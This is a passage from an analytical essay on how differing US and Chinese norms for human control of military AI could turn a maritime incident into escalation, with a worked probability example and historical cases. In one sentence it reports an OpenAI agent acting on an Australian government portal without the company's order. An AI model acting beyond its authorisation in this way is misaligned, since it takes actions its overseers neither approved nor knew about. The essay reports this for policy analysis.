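The A Coruña figure comes from the list of endorsing countries in the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026). An international commission linked to the summits had recommended a binding agreement on human control over decisions to authorise nuclear use, but the declaration left this out. Even so, neither Washington nor Beijing endorsed the declaration.

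The American explanation at the UN does not account for this refusal, since the REAIM summits are the kind of talks outside the UN that Washington says it welcomes. China's official account, translated in Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, also gives no reason for declining to sign. The Chinese delegate, Li Chijiang, told the summit that "relevant weapon systems" must always remain under human control and that the UN should play its due role. He also called on countries to stop pursuing absolute military advantage.

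Jin Liang, a reporter for the Beijing Daily, gave a fuller explanation in the same account. He argued that China found phrases such as "responsible use" too vague, feared that the rules would preserve the lead of countries that already had the technology, and wanted room to catch up. He thought the Americans wanted to protect their own lead, and that both countries doubted anyone could verify the rules. His explanation is plausible, but it is one journalist's opinion and especially unreliable on American motives.

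The two governments were no closer to agreement in the autumn of 2026. The Russian news site CNews (2026) reports that at the UN Security Council in September, the American representative rejected global governance of AI, while China called for limits and close cooperation. Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, accused "some major powers" of trying to keep their technological superiority through monopoly.

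Resolution 80/23 had put AI in nuclear command back on the Assembly's agenda for that autumn. The First Committee was voting on other nuclear texts by 27 October, according to Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026), but it is unclear whether either government changed its position on AI. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a result that is probably from 2026, since it matches neither of the previous year's counts. The total does not show how Washington and Beijing voted.

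In December, 75 countries at a review conference for the treaty banning nuclear weapons called on nuclear-armed states to keep those weapons fully under human control. ETV Bharat (2026) reports that all nine nuclear-armed states stayed away.

### Agreement in words and in practice

Washington and Beijing both say that a person must decide whether to use nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi made that statement in 2024, but in May CNAS (2026) was still urging Trump to reaffirm it with Xi. Trump and Xi agreed in September to hold talks on AI, which may give their officials a chance to discuss what the statement means.

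The two governments' open disagreement is mostly about who should make the rules. China wants the UN to have a large role, and the United States rejects that. But China has given up little so far by supporting the UN. It apparently voted for a resolution that arranged more discussion, and abstained on the texts about nuclear command and autonomous weapons, which came closer to restricting its own forces.

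The term "human control" hides differences that could be dangerous in a crisis. Under American law, only the president can order nuclear use. Chinese orders would most likely come from the Central Military Commission, which Xi chairs, and outsiders do not know whether he could give one alone. Both arrangements count as human control, but they may offer different chances for someone to object. The two countries may also involve people at different stages of warning and assessment, or give them very different amounts of time at the same stages.

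The two militaries' practices could also be similar. *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) reports that the Chinese military's newspaper regularly says machines may sort sensor data and draft options while the commander keeps final authority. The Pentagon describes its planned network of AI agents in much the same way. If each military follows its own description, a person will give authorisation and machines will handle most of the earlier stages, at least in conventional war. Lim doubts that China's military can keep its promise, and outsiders cannot easily check whether either military does what it says.

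American and Chinese experts in a dialogue between the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University compiled parallel lists of definitions so that each side could see what the other meant by a term. The American list, Brookings' *glossary of artificial intelligence terms*, is explicitly unofficial, so officers in either country cannot use it to establish what the other government has promised.

In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang warned that governments could stretch the meaning of "meaningful human control." The warning applies to the Chinese vessel that fires on an American destroyer. If Beijing said the vessel was under human control, meaning that an officer could have recalled it, an American official might think an officer had approved the shot and conclude that China had chosen to start a war.

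## How differing norms could turn a crisis into a war

An American official who misunderstands the phrase "under human control" has made a small mistake, and most small mistakes do not start wars. The argument that this one could has four premises:

1. The two militaries differ in what they let machines do without fresh human approval.
2. Each side misjudges the other's practice, partly by mirror-imaging.
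3. In a crisis, the misjudgement makes an act that nobody ordered, or that a commander ordered for a limited purpose, look like part of a planned attack.
4. A government that believes a planned attack has begun is under more pressure to strike.

The argument needs all four, and there is a serious objection to each.

### Whether practice differs

Qi Haotian of Peking University doubts that US and Chinese norms are far apart. In *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a Tsinghua University collection, Qi compares Directive 3000.09 and the Political Declaration with China's position papers and finds them "not fundamentally at odds, in spirit". If the two countries' practices are as similar as these documents, an officer who assumes the other side's rules resemble their own will usually be right.

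However, Qi compares only statements of principle. Two navies could both say that a human was on the loop even if one gave an officer 30 seconds to cancel a drone boat's shot and the other made one officer responsible for 20 boats at once. In a response to Melanie Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University warns that the human role in many such systems amounts to formal approval or symbolic oversight.

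In 2016 China seized an American underwater drone, calling it a hazard to navigation. The United States said the seizure was unlawful because the drone was a "sovereign immune vessel", and China returned it after days of argument. James Johnson, in *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Warfare*, uses the episode to show how unclear the rules for new technology are in contested waters. The dispute concerned the drone's legal status, so it is only weak evidence about AI.

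The premise is still plausible because it requires only that some of the US and Chinese weapons likely to encounter each other near Taiwan follow different rules. The two militaries have different command systems and review procedures, so they are unlikely to choose the same settings for every vessel, missile and cyber tool. But this is an inference, and it does not show how large the differences are.

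### How each side could misjudge the other

Mirror-imaging starts with missing information. An American analyst who cannot find out when a Chinese vessel is allowed to fire still has to advise a commander, and may assume without noticing that the vessel follows American rules.

Western analysts have made this kind of mistake about Russia. In *Waltzing into uncertainty*, Luba Zatsepina (2026) describes a persistent belief that Russia was exploiting a "yield gap", in which its smaller nuclear weapons would leave the United States without a proportionate reply. Specialists who studied Russian doctrine found no such reasoning and concluded that Russia expected American restraint because the United States had limited interests in distant regional wars. China might be different, but its military publishes so little about AI that a wrong guess would be harder to correct.

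Officials can also misjudge a rival for reasons unrelated to their own country's rules. Leaders tend to see adversaries as more centralised, disciplined and coordinated than they are, according to *Nuclear Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare* (Johnson, 2023). The Communist Party's claim to absolute leadership over the Chinese military makes this mistake especially easy for Americans. A Chinese official could make a similar mistake by assuming that everything an American drone does reflects White House policy.

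However, the Pentagon's Irregular Warfare Center says that Beijing is building AI capabilities "while declining to define the limits". If a Chinese vessel fired, an officer who believes this should be quick to suspect that no human ordered it to. If officers do react this way, misjudging China would make an accident easier to recognise, and the argument would fail at this step.

Officials may hold both pictures of the rival, though, and a crisis affects which one they use. Johnson cites the political scientist Robert Jervis, who wrote that decision-makers expecting hostility will take ambiguous information as confirming it. Recklessness can also look hostile. If Beijing sent an armed vessel towards an American destroyer with loose instructions, officials in Washington might conclude that Chinese leaders had accepted the risk that it would fire and were responsible if it did.

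Better intelligence would help, but the important facts are hard to collect. Colin Kahl, also responding to Sisson, points out that an observer can rarely tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Even an accurate report could become outdated if a commander changed a setting. Some misjudgement therefore seems likely, but it is much less certain whether officials would overestimate or underestimate the degree of human control.

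### How an accident can look like an attack

Sisson divides a military AI crisis into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. The injured country sees the action and suffers the effect, but does not see how the crisis began. The destroyer's crew would see the same missile whether the cause was an error that engineers can identify, an error hidden inside the AI model, a distorted signal or a commander's order. In the Tsinghua collection, Xiao Qian warns that governments may increasingly mistake system failures for hostile intent.

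A limited order can cause the same confusion. Suppose a Chinese commander tells a group of vessels to jam an American radar for ten minutes so that a damaged ship can escape. American officers might reasonably think the commander is blinding them before a missile attack.

Experienced officials would consider more than the shot itself. A government that had decided to invade Taiwan would probably not begin with one vessel firing on one destroyer. Petrov doubted the Soviet alarm in 1983 for a similar reason. The dispute over the underwater drone also ended peacefully, although nobody had died and both governments had days to talk.

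Coordinated fire is a less reliable sign of a deliberate attack when software controls the weapons. Johnson observes that human errors seldom repeat in the same way, while AI systems may fail simultaneously and repeatedly. If five vessels run the same program and meet the same unfamiliar radar signal, all five may fire within minutes. To the American fleet, this would look like the coordination an experienced officer would expect in a real attack.

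Automated defences could add to the confusion. In the proposals that The Straits Times describes, Tianjiao Jiang worries about defensive AI that automatically responds to suspicious activity on a network. The other country could mistake the response for an attack and retaliate before anyone understood what had happened. An American officer investigating the shot at the destroyer might learn that Chinese software had also begun disrupting American communications, and see the two events as parts of one plan.

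Beijing could try to explain, but it may not know what happened either. In 2026 an OpenAI agent acted on an Australian government portal without an order from the company, which learned of it only later. If Australian officials had asked straight away, OpenAI's staff might honestly have denied any involvement.

A Chinese spokesman in the same position might deny that a Chinese vessel had fired. If American radar recordings showed that it had, officials in Washington would probably treat the denial as a lie and doubt his next explanation, even if that one was true. Saying nothing would avoid a false statement, but the officials could take it as a sign of guilt.

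### Whether belief in an attack creates pressure to strike

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz thought that nuclear weapons make leaders cautious. In the passages that Zatsepina quotes, he argued that leaders will avoid a nuclear war because they can easily calculate what it would do to them. An attack on one destroyer would not threaten America's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons. Even a president certain that Xi had ordered the attack could demand an explanation, move ships out of range or wait.

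This is a strong argument against a single shot leading directly to a nuclear strike, but the pressure to strike early would fall on conventional forces first. Missile batteries, airfields and satellites are much less useful after an enemy has hit them. Johnson writes that China emphasizes seizing the initiative early in a conventional war, and that the United States has a strong incentive to attack China's mobile missiles and their command networks. Each side knows roughly what the other would like to destroy, so each has a reason to fear striking second. This is Schelling's reciprocal fear of surprise attack, applied to conventional weapons.

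Attacks on those targets could bring nuclear weapons into the crisis through entanglement. The two countries may also have different expectations of how a war would escalate. Chinese strategists have been confident that a conventional war would stay conventional. Johnson thinks Washington may overestimate the chance that Beijing would use nuclear weapons first and underestimate how heavily it would retaliate. Chinese leaders could therefore approve a conventional strike they thought carried little nuclear risk, and American leaders could see it as a step towards nuclear war.

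There is little evidence on how often leaders would respond this way. Johnson admits that his arguments about nuclear crises, like Schelling's, are mostly deductive because empirical evidence is limited. Waltz's argument has the same weakness, since nobody knows how much of the restraint since 1945 was due to caution and how much to luck.

### A worked example

The following example is invented, and its numbers are not estimates of real risk. An uncrewed vessel has fired on a destroyer, and the destroyer's government must decide whether to retaliate at once or wait.

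Before the shot, they put the probability that the rival has ordered an attack at 0.1. The probability of such a shot is 0.9 if the rival has ordered an attack. Without an order, it is 0.001 under strict rules, which require human approval for each use of force, and 0.05 under permissive rules, which let the vessel fire on its own.

In 10,000 identical hypothetical crises, the rival orders an attack in 1,000, and the vessel fires in 900 of those. In the other 9,000, it fires without an order nine times under strict rules and 450 times under permissive ones. The officials know only that the vessel has fired, so they need to know what share of all the shots were ordered.

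| After the shot | Officials assume strict rules | Officials assume permissive rules |
|---|---|---|
| Shots with an order | 900 | 900 |
| Shots without an order | 9 | 450 |
| Belief that the rival ordered the shot | 900 / 909 = 0.99 | 900 / 1,350 = 0.67 |
| Expected cost of waiting | 99 | 67 |
| Cost of retaliating now | 70 | 70 |
| Cheaper choice | Retaliate | Wait |

Waiting leads to a loss of 100 if the attack is real and no loss if it is not. If p is the probability officials assign to the rival having ordered the shot, the expected loss from waiting is 100p. Retaliating now leads to a loss of 70 either way, so it has the smaller expected loss when p is above 0.7. The same officials would therefore retaliate if p were 0.99 and wait if it were 0.67, depending only on which rule they assumed the rival followed.

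If officials assume the rival's rules are strict when they are permissive, they will be almost certain that they are under attack, even though one in three shots would be fired without an order. Officials who mistake strict rules for permissive ones will wait when the attack is almost certainly real.

If the other numbers stay the same, officials' assumption about the rival's rules changes their decision only when the initial chance of an ordered attack is between about 0.003 and 0.115. Below that range they would wait under either assumption, and above it they would retaliate under either. Misjudging the rival's rules would therefore be most dangerous while officials still thought war unlikely.

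If two vessels fire and the rival's rules are permissive, officials who treat the shots as independent will calculate a 0.97 chance that the rival ordered them. But if the vessels share a software fault, so that one never fires by mistake without the other, the correct figure is 0.64. Officials who know the rival's rules are permissive but overlook the shared fault would still retaliate when they should wait.

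The example leaves out options other than retaliating or waiting, such as jamming the vessel or sinking it. It also leaves out the possibility that a local commander ordered the shot as a limited act, without approval from the capital. Retaliating against an accident could also do more harm than retaliating against a real attack, because it might start a war that nobody wanted. If that harm were 100 instead of 70, the threshold would rise to about 0.77, but the assumed rule would still determine the response.

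The probabilities are a more serious weakness, because Sisson notes that there is no widely accepted way to estimate the chance of any military AI crisis, and Sun adds that there is too little data on real failures. The example shows that a wrong assumption about a rival's rules can change a rational decision, but it cannot show that American or Chinese officials are close to the point where it would.

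### Unequal speed

Different rules can also lead the two sides to react at different speeds. Suppose American software lets officers assess a shot and propose a response in ten minutes, while Chinese officers need three hours to find out what happened and clear an explanation with Beijing. The Americans would have to decide before the explanation arrived.

Three hours may be optimistic. Carla Freeman, of the Johns Hopkins School of Advanced International Studies, writes in a passage quoted by The Straits Times that nobody in the Chinese system wants to communicate with the United States until the top leaders settle on a response, which she thinks "may take days if not longer". American officials who expected a prompt apology for an accident might take this ordinary delay as a sign that the shot was deliberate.

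The slower country also has reason to hurry. If Chinese commanders believed American forces could strike within ten minutes, they might act on the first report or let machines respond for them. Johnson thinks this fear could tempt a country to automate even nuclear retaliation, but China seems more likely to automate air defence or cyber operations, where fewer people would object.

In the worked example, speed affects how much harm waiting does. If the rival could follow the first shot with a much larger attack within minutes, the harm from waiting under a real attack might be 120 instead of 100. The threshold for retaliating would fall from 0.7 to 0.58, and officials would retaliate whichever rule they assumed. If they could safely wait a day for more evidence, the harm from waiting might be below 70, and retaliating at once would never be the less harmful choice.

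A government could use faster analysis to give its leaders more time to think, but it might not, because leaders under pressure often settle on the first ideas they hear. AI Frontiers points out that many of the most dangerous options American officials considered in the Cuban missile crisis came up in its first days and were later rejected. Software that produced a polished list of options in the first ten minutes could remove the delay that allowed officials to reconsider.

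### Fear that the rival has delegated more

A government may loosen its own rules on military AI because it thinks its rival already has, and there is a hint of this reasoning in the Pentagon's new targeting doctrine. The rival can then cite the change as a reason to delegate more to its own AI, so each side's fear about the other could come true even if it was mistaken at first.

A weaker country might also deliberately let machines respond automatically to make a stronger one hesitate to attack, because nobody could be sure of stopping the response. Johnson notes that such a threat is hard to demonstrate before a crisis. If the stronger country did not know about the threat, it would not be deterred, and the automatic response would come as a surprise.

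In the worked example, officials who believe that the rival has permissive rules on delegation are less certain that any particular shot was ordered, so they are more willing to wait. But permissive rules also make unordered shots 50 times as common. If one government loosens its rules without the other finding out, the other will face many more accidental shots and still interpret each one as almost certainly a deliberate attack.

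### Theories of deterrence in AI advice

Officials may get their first explanation of a shot from a decision-support system, whose developers had to decide what counts as hostile behaviour. Zatsepina argues that such a system will reflect its own country's theory of deterrence and may therefore misread a rival with a different one. The system could give bad advice even if it works as its developers intended.

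Russia provides an example. In English, deterrence usually means preventing an attack by threatening to respond to it. The Russian term *sderzhivanie* is closer to "restraining" or "holding back", and it can include acting early to stop an opponent from going further. Russian leaders might therefore use a small amount of force as a warning. A Western AI system that treated any use of force as proof that deterrence had failed could classify the warning as the start of a war.

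The same thing could happen with China, although Zatsepina's evidence does not show that it would. Suppose the Chinese military fires a conventional missile into empty sea near Guam, hoping that an early show of willingness to fight will keep American ships away and prevent a battle. An American system trained to look for the opening moves of an invasion might recommend destroying the launchers before they fire again. A Chinese system could similarly misread an American pause meant to allow talks as time to reload.

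Long before modern AI, the Soviet Union developed a computer program called VRYAN to warn its leaders of an American first strike. According to Johnson, people often fed it biased data, and its results deepened the Kremlin's fear that the United States was seeking the ability to strike first.

AI might also help officials understand a rival. Some of the scholars Zatsepina cites suggest that officials could use it to explore more scenarios or clarify what an adversary would find intolerable. Zatsepina replies that these benefits depend on transparent algorithms, agreed protocols and mutual trust, which nuclear rivals rarely have. Her conditions seem too strict for some uses, since an American staff could use a model to set out the Chinese side of a crisis without any help from Beijing. But if developers trained the model on Chinese articles that mostly summarise American ideas, the staff might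 mistake American thinking in its output for Chinese thinking.

Zatsepina analyses concepts and makes no claim about how Russia uses AI in nuclear decisions. She identifies a way AI advice could go wrong, but the size of the effect will depend on what developers build and how readily officials question the advice.

### Whether AI must control nuclear weapons

AI Frontiers argues that political pressures would keep any government from letting a machine launch nuclear weapons. Elected leaders would face public outrage, since only 3 per cent of Americans think people should trust information from AI even "almost all of the time". Authoritarian leaders are even less willing to give up important decisions. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals from the Chinese military found none for using AI in nuclear decisions, though the most secret projects might not appear in published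 requests.

The objection is probably correct, but none of the four premises requires a machine to launch a nuclear weapon. Conventional and cyber acts are enough to start the escalation. A vessel could fire without an order, American forces could retaliate against missile bases and command networks, and Chinese leaders could then fear losing their ability to respond with nuclear weapons. A person would still make any decision to order a nuclear strike. AI Frontiers accepts much of this, arguing that AI makes war more likely through arms racing, miscalculation and the speed of new weapons, even though people will still decide whether to launch nuclear weapons.

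Johnson (2022) imagines such a war without fully autonomous weapons in *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War*. At 06:30 a Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel and sinks it. Cyber intrusions and Chinese military movements follow, and at 07:20 an American decision-support system recommends a show of force. The White House sends a bomber. A Chinese system detects heavier American military communications and recommends a limited conventional strike on Guam and other American assets, which Chinese leaders authorise at 07:50. Five minutes later the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike, and American leaders accept the recommendation.

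The story shows how people could approve every major step and still lose control of events. But it is fiction, and its leaders accept the machines' advice with remarkably little resistance. The two countries in the story also have very similar systems, so it illustrates the danger of hurried decisions better than the danger of different norms.

A reported incident from the spring of 2026 makes parts of the story easier to believe. Ruberry (2026), summarising a CNN investigation in *Experts warn of AI warfare risk*, writes that American forces prepared to intercept a Chinese ship in the Middle East after an AI chatbot misidentified its cargo. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives more of CNN's account. An American analyst had used a chatbot to combine public information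 with secret intercepts about the cargo, and then used AI to write a report saying that the ship was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Aircraft were already in the air and personnel were preparing to board when a closer review found the error.

One of CNN's sources said the mistake "almost started a war". This may be an exaggeration, since Beijing could have responded to the boarding of one ship with a protest. The incident is not evidence about differing norms, because the false report would have been just as dangerous if both countries had followed the same rules. But it shows that an AI error can bring armed forces close to a confrontation without an autonomous weapon or any AI in nuclear command. If the boarding had gone ahead, Chinese officials would have been right to think that an American commander had ordered it, but they would have had no way of knowing that the order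 was based on a chatbot's mistake.

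## Whether difference, permissiveness or opacity is the danger

Some dangers from military AI do not depend on divergent norms, as the chatbot's mistake about the Chinese ship showed. The phrase "divergent norms" also conflates three conditions. The two countries' rules may differ, one or both sets of rules may be permissive, and the two governments may not know each other's rules.

Difference, permissiveness and opacity often occur together, but each can exist alone. If both navies let their vessels fire without approval and published the fact, their rules would be permissive but neither different nor opaque. If both required an officer to approve every shot but kept this secret, opacity would be the only problem. The distinction matters because a change that reduces one problem can worsen another. For example, Washington could close a gap with Beijing by loosening American rules, but more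 weapons could then fire by mistake.

### Four cases from the worked example

In the worked example, officials retaliate after a shot if they put the chance that the rival ordered it above 0.7. They put it at 0.99 if they assume strict rules and 0.67 if they assume permissive ones. Either assumption can be right or wrong, which gives four cases. The last two columns show shares of all crises, including those in which the vessel never fires.

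| Rival's real rules | Rules officials assume | Response to a shot | Retaliation against an unordered shot | Ordered shots left unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Strict | Retaliate | 0.0009 | 0 |
| Permissive | Strict | Retaliate | 0.045 | 0 |
| Strict | Permissive | Wait | 0 | 0.09 |
| Permissive | Permissive | Wait | 0 | 0.09 |

If officials correctly believe that the rival's rules are strict, they retaliate against an accident in 9 of every 10,000 crises. If they believe this but the rules are actually permissive, they do so in 450. Officials who assume the rules are permissive never retaliate, so they avoid this mistake but leave 900 ordered shots unanswered per 10,000 crises, whether or not their assumption is right.

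The table doesn't include the officials' own rules, so in this arithmetic a difference between the two countries does harm only if it gives officials a false belief. Mirror-imaging could lead an American official used to strict rules to retaliate against accidents, and a Chinese official used to permissive rules to wait during a real attack. If the two navies had the same rules, mirror-imaging would give both officials the right answer by luck. The table also leaves out unequal speed, which is an exception because a slow explanation arrives late even when both sides expect it to.

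Permissive rules can be dangerous even when the other side understands them. Suppose the loss from retaliating is 60 instead of 70, which lowers the threshold for retaliating to 0.6. Officials who know that the rival is permissive still put the chance of an order at 0.67, so they retaliate. They are wrong in 4.5% of crises, as often as if they had thought the rival was strict.

At the original loss values, permissiveness does more harm than misunderstanding. Over 10,000 crises, the total loss is 63,630 under strict rules that officials understand, 90,000 under permissive rules that they understand, and 94,500 under permissive rules that they mistake for strict ones. But if retaliating against an accident carried a loss of 200, because it started a war nobody wanted, the three totals would be 64,800, 90,000 and 153,000, and misunderstanding would do more harm.

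Officials may also realise that they do not know the rival's rules. In this example, if they think strict and permissive rules equally likely, they will put the chance that the rival ordered the shot at 0.80 and retaliate, as they would if they wrongly assumed the rules were strict. They would have to be about 85 per cent sure that the rules were permissive before waiting became the better choice.

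Some historical evidence suggests that military differences cause harm by creating false beliefs. Twomey (2005), in *The military lens*, studied three cases of attempted deterrence between the United States and China early in the Cold War. In the two around the Korean War, deterrence failed. The two countries had different ideas of how to win a war, and each relied on its own to send signals, interpret the other's and judge who was stronger. In the Taiwan Strait, their ideas were much more alike, and they avoided both misperception and conflict. Burbach (2015), reviewing *The Military Lens*, the book based on this research, found the case strong. But three cases are few, and the two countries may have avoided conflict in the strait for other reasons, such as the strength of the American fleet.

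Twomey's explanation also suggests that disclosure might not be enough. A Chinese general could read every American rule on autonomous weapons and still misjudge what a shot meant, because he would interpret the rules through his own idea of how a war begins.

### When both sides know the rules are permissive

Suppose American and Chinese vessels are all allowed to fire without approval, and both governments know it. At the original threshold, neither government retaliates after a single shot. But each could exploit the other's restraint by ordering a shot and blaming the software. If this temptation raised the initial chance of an ordered attack from 0.10 to 0.12, officials who saw a shot would put the chance that the rival had ordered it at 0.71. They would then retaliate, and in 0.044 of crises they would be retaliating for a shot the rival had not ordered.

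Shared understanding may also come too late. If vessels on both sides return fire automatically, they could fight a small battle before anyone in either capital had formed a view of the first shot. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, recalls a legend about King Arthur in which two suspicious armies were negotiating when a soldier drew his sword to kill a snake. Others thought a battle had begun and drew theirs, and a slaughter followed. This could have happened even if both armies had the same rules.

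### When one side is publicly strict

A country that announces strict rules and follows them causes few accidents, and its rival seldom retaliates by mistake. But the country has more trouble convincing its rival that a shot was a malfunction, because the rival will be 99 per cent sure that someone ordered it.

The greater danger is that the country's forces do not follow its announced rules. If a government declares strict rules in peacetime and quietly loosens them in a crisis, its rival moves from the first row of the table to the second, and would have been safer if it had never believed the declaration.

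Something similar happened at the start of the Second World War. Britain and Germany had both accepted a rule against sinking merchant or passenger ships without providing for the safety of the people on board. Hitler hoped to avoid fighting Britain and the United States, so German submarine captains had strict orders to obey it. On 3 September 1939, the day Britain declared war, the German submarine U-30 torpedoed the British liner *Athenia*, and 112 people died. Hitler and the head of his navy were convinced that no German submarine could have done it. Britain claimed that the attack was intentional and took defensive measures, which German submariners cited when asking for permission to attack merchant ships freely. By October, Germany was waging largely unrestricted submarine warfare against Britain.

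Legro thinks the crew's training explains the sinking better than the confusion of war does. German submariners learned to be aggressive and never miss an opportunity, and on the eve of war they needed instructions on how to follow the rule. British submariners trained mostly to gather intelligence and attack warships. That December, the British submarine *Salmon* found the German liner *Bremen* within easy range. It surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the law required, but a German aircraft drove it away. The *Salmon* could lawfully have sunk the *Bremen* because the liner was serving as a troopship.

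The two navies declared the same rule but trained their crews differently. A modern navy could repeat the German mistake if its written rules required approval for every shot but it rewarded crews for firing first.

### When ambiguity deters

Some governments may want their rivals to be unsure. Schelling described two mountain climbers tied together, one of whom wants to frighten the other into giving way. A threat to jump is hard to believe because both would die, but the climber can move closer to the edge, where either might slip. An armed vessel with unknown instructions might work the same way, because an American captain who cannot rule out a shot that no one ordered may stay further from the Chinese coast.

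Several writers have claimed that vague nuclear threats can also deter. Henry Kissinger argued in 1956 that the mere existence of Soviet nuclear weapons made open threats unnecessary. According to research cited in *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), most Chinese experts think that Russia's largely ambiguous nuclear signals have deterred Western escalation. A government that holds this view has a reason to keep its rules on AI vague as well.

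Schwartz and Horowitz compared ambiguous and explicit nuclear threats in survey experiments with British members of parliament and two samples of the British public. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia and a Russian threat meant to limit NATO's help. Explicit threats were more credible than ambiguous ones and made participants more willing to back down. Some evidence, though inconsistent, suggested that an automated launch system made an explicit threat stronger still. Automated threats also had a drawback for the country making them, because they increased public support for military spending compared with ambiguous threats.

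This weakens the claim that ambiguity is the better deterrent, but the experiments were about threats to use nuclear weapons, not about navies hiding their vessels' instructions. A navy may want that secrecy mainly so that it can deny having ordered a shot. Secrecy could help keep rivals away before a crisis, but it could be disastrous once a vessel has fired, because officials who are unsure of the rules will retaliate at the original threshold.

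A permissive government could benefit from revealing its rules, because a rival that knew them would wait after an accident. But a government planning an attack would also want its rival to wait, and could make the same claim about its rules. Outsiders could not easily check that claim, so secrecy can persist even when both governments would benefit from the truth being known.

It is also unclear how much of the present secrecy is deliberate. RSIS noted in October 2025 that recent American and Chinese AI policies did not mention AI's role in NC3, and asked whether this reflected a lack of attention or a wish to preserve an advantage. The Trump administration also decided to skip the Nuclear Posture Review, which had set out each administration's nuclear policy since 1994. Whatever the reason for that decision, foreign planners now have one fewer public document to consult.

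### Whether the American strategy of 2026 narrows the gap

The Department of War's January strategy calls the military's adoption of AI "a race", which suggests that American practice may become more permissive. Annett and Giordano, in *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power*, interpret the department's push for AI as a change in who makes decisions. That push includes plans to put commercial language models such as Grok on the department's classified and unclassified networks, but using a language model to draft plans does not authorize a drone boat to fire.

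The strategy's language on responsible AI is also weaker evidence than it first appears. Defense One (2026) quotes a heading about replacing "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". The passage under it rejects diversity programmes and AI models with "ideological 'tuning'", neither of which affects when a weapon may fire. The strategy clearly calls for speed, but any new permission to fire would have to come from other orders.

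More permissive American practice would narrow the gap if Chinese vessels can already fire alone, and widen it if Communist Party leaders insist on approving important shots. The number of accidents would rise either way. With the worked example's figures, a strict American fleet and a permissive Chinese one would fire a total of 459 unordered shots if each went through 10,000 crises, while two permissive fleets would fire 900.

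With a narrower gap, American officials who assumed that Chinese vessels followed American rules would be right more often, and Chinese officials who had read the strategy would be less likely to assume that American rules were strict. But accurate beliefs prevent wrongful retaliation only if officials can safely wait. In the earlier variation with faster weapons, officials who knew exactly how permissive their rival's rules were would still retaliate. The strategy could therefore make a crisis more dangerous even as it brought American and Chinese practice closer together.

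### Overconfidence as a rival explanation

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging capabilities at the Pentagon from 2022 to 2024, argues that much depends on whether people's beliefs about AI match what it can do. Differences in norms are not central to his explanation of the danger. He expects people's beliefs about AI to pass through three periods as the technology develops.

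In the automation bias period, people trust AI more than its performance justifies. Horowitz's military example is from 2003, when American Patriot missile crews put too much trust in the system's ability to tell friend from foe and fired on friendly aircraft. He also cites experiments in which people with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid did worse at a monitoring task than people without one. Those with the aid missed events it failed to flag, and followed its advice even when fully reliable indicators contradicted it.

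Accidents and disappointment can then lead to a trust gap, in which people doubt the technology too much even as it improves. Union generals in the American Civil War were slow to adopt repeating rifles that already worked, preferring the muzzle-loaders their soldiers knew. A nuclear force with this attitude might reject software that could expose a false alarm. With more experience, people reach what Horowitz calls the calibrated period, when their confidence matches the system's performance.

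Horowitz thinks the risk is greatest when armed forces are enthusiastic enough to deploy AI before researchers have solved its main safety problems. Faster progress could reduce the risk by solving those problems sooner, but so could very slow progress, because commanders would see that the systems were not ready.

His explanation and the divergence argument lead to different predictions. If overconfidence is the main cause, two countries with identical rules could be in great danger while both overrate their AI. The danger should also fall as officers gain experience with AI, even between countries whose rules remain far apart. If misjudged differences are the main cause, officers' experience with their own AI will help much less, because it teaches them little about the rival's rules.

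Overconfidence could also produce the result shown in the second row of the table, even if both sides had the same rules and kept nothing secret. Suppose a navy believes that its vessels fire by mistake in one crisis in 1,000, when the true figure is one in 20. It could honestly give its rival the wrong number, and the rival would retaliate against accidents, believing that almost every shot was deliberate.

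Little evidence is available to test either explanation. Horowitz acknowledges that his three periods are a simplified model, and that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through hype and disappointment. His model explains why a government might adopt permissive rules better than it explains how a rival would interpret a shot. Both explanations could be partly right, since a government that overrates its AI is more likely to let it fire without approval.

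### Whether interests matter more than norms

Another objection is that norms of any kind have little influence in war. *Culture and Preferences in the International Cooperation Two-Step* (Legro 2014) describes the conventional view that external, material concerns dominate decisions to use force. On this view, the American response to a shot would depend much less on rules for drone boats than on Taiwan's value to Washington and the balance of forces. Horowitz also gives capabilities a large role by emphasizing confidence in a second strike.

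The worked example partly supports this view. If the two countries were already close to war over Taiwan, officials would probably retaliate whichever rule they assumed.

The history of the laws of war gives some support to both sides. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) finds that countries have generally obeyed treaties on chemical weapons but not limits on attacking civilians. Fear of retaliation may not fully explain the restraint over chemical weapons. *The Culture of National Security* points out that countries have also refrained from using them against enemies who could not reply in kind. For example, the United States did not use gas against Japan in the Second World War. A rule requiring human approval may be harder to sustain than a ban on gas, because a rival can detect a gas attack but may never learn whether an officer approved a shot.

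Legro's study of bombing is a more direct test, because it compares how two governments responded to possible accidents. At the start of the Second World War, Britain and Germany agreed to avoid bombing undefended civilians and cities. In May 1940 British aircraft bombed Mönchengladbach, possibly by accident. Hitler reportedly dismissed the early British raids as unintended, and Germany did not retaliate in kind. On 24 August twelve German bombers missed their targets east of London and hit the city, killing four people. Churchill called for retaliation the next day, and Britain sent about 100 bombers against Berlin.

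Legro attributes the contrast largely to the two air forces' beliefs about how to fight. The German air force mainly prepared to support troops on the ground, while bombing an enemy's homeland was central to British thinking. But the two countries' interests may explain more than he allows. Germany was winning in France in May and Hitler wanted peace with Britain, while Britain faced a possible invasion in August.

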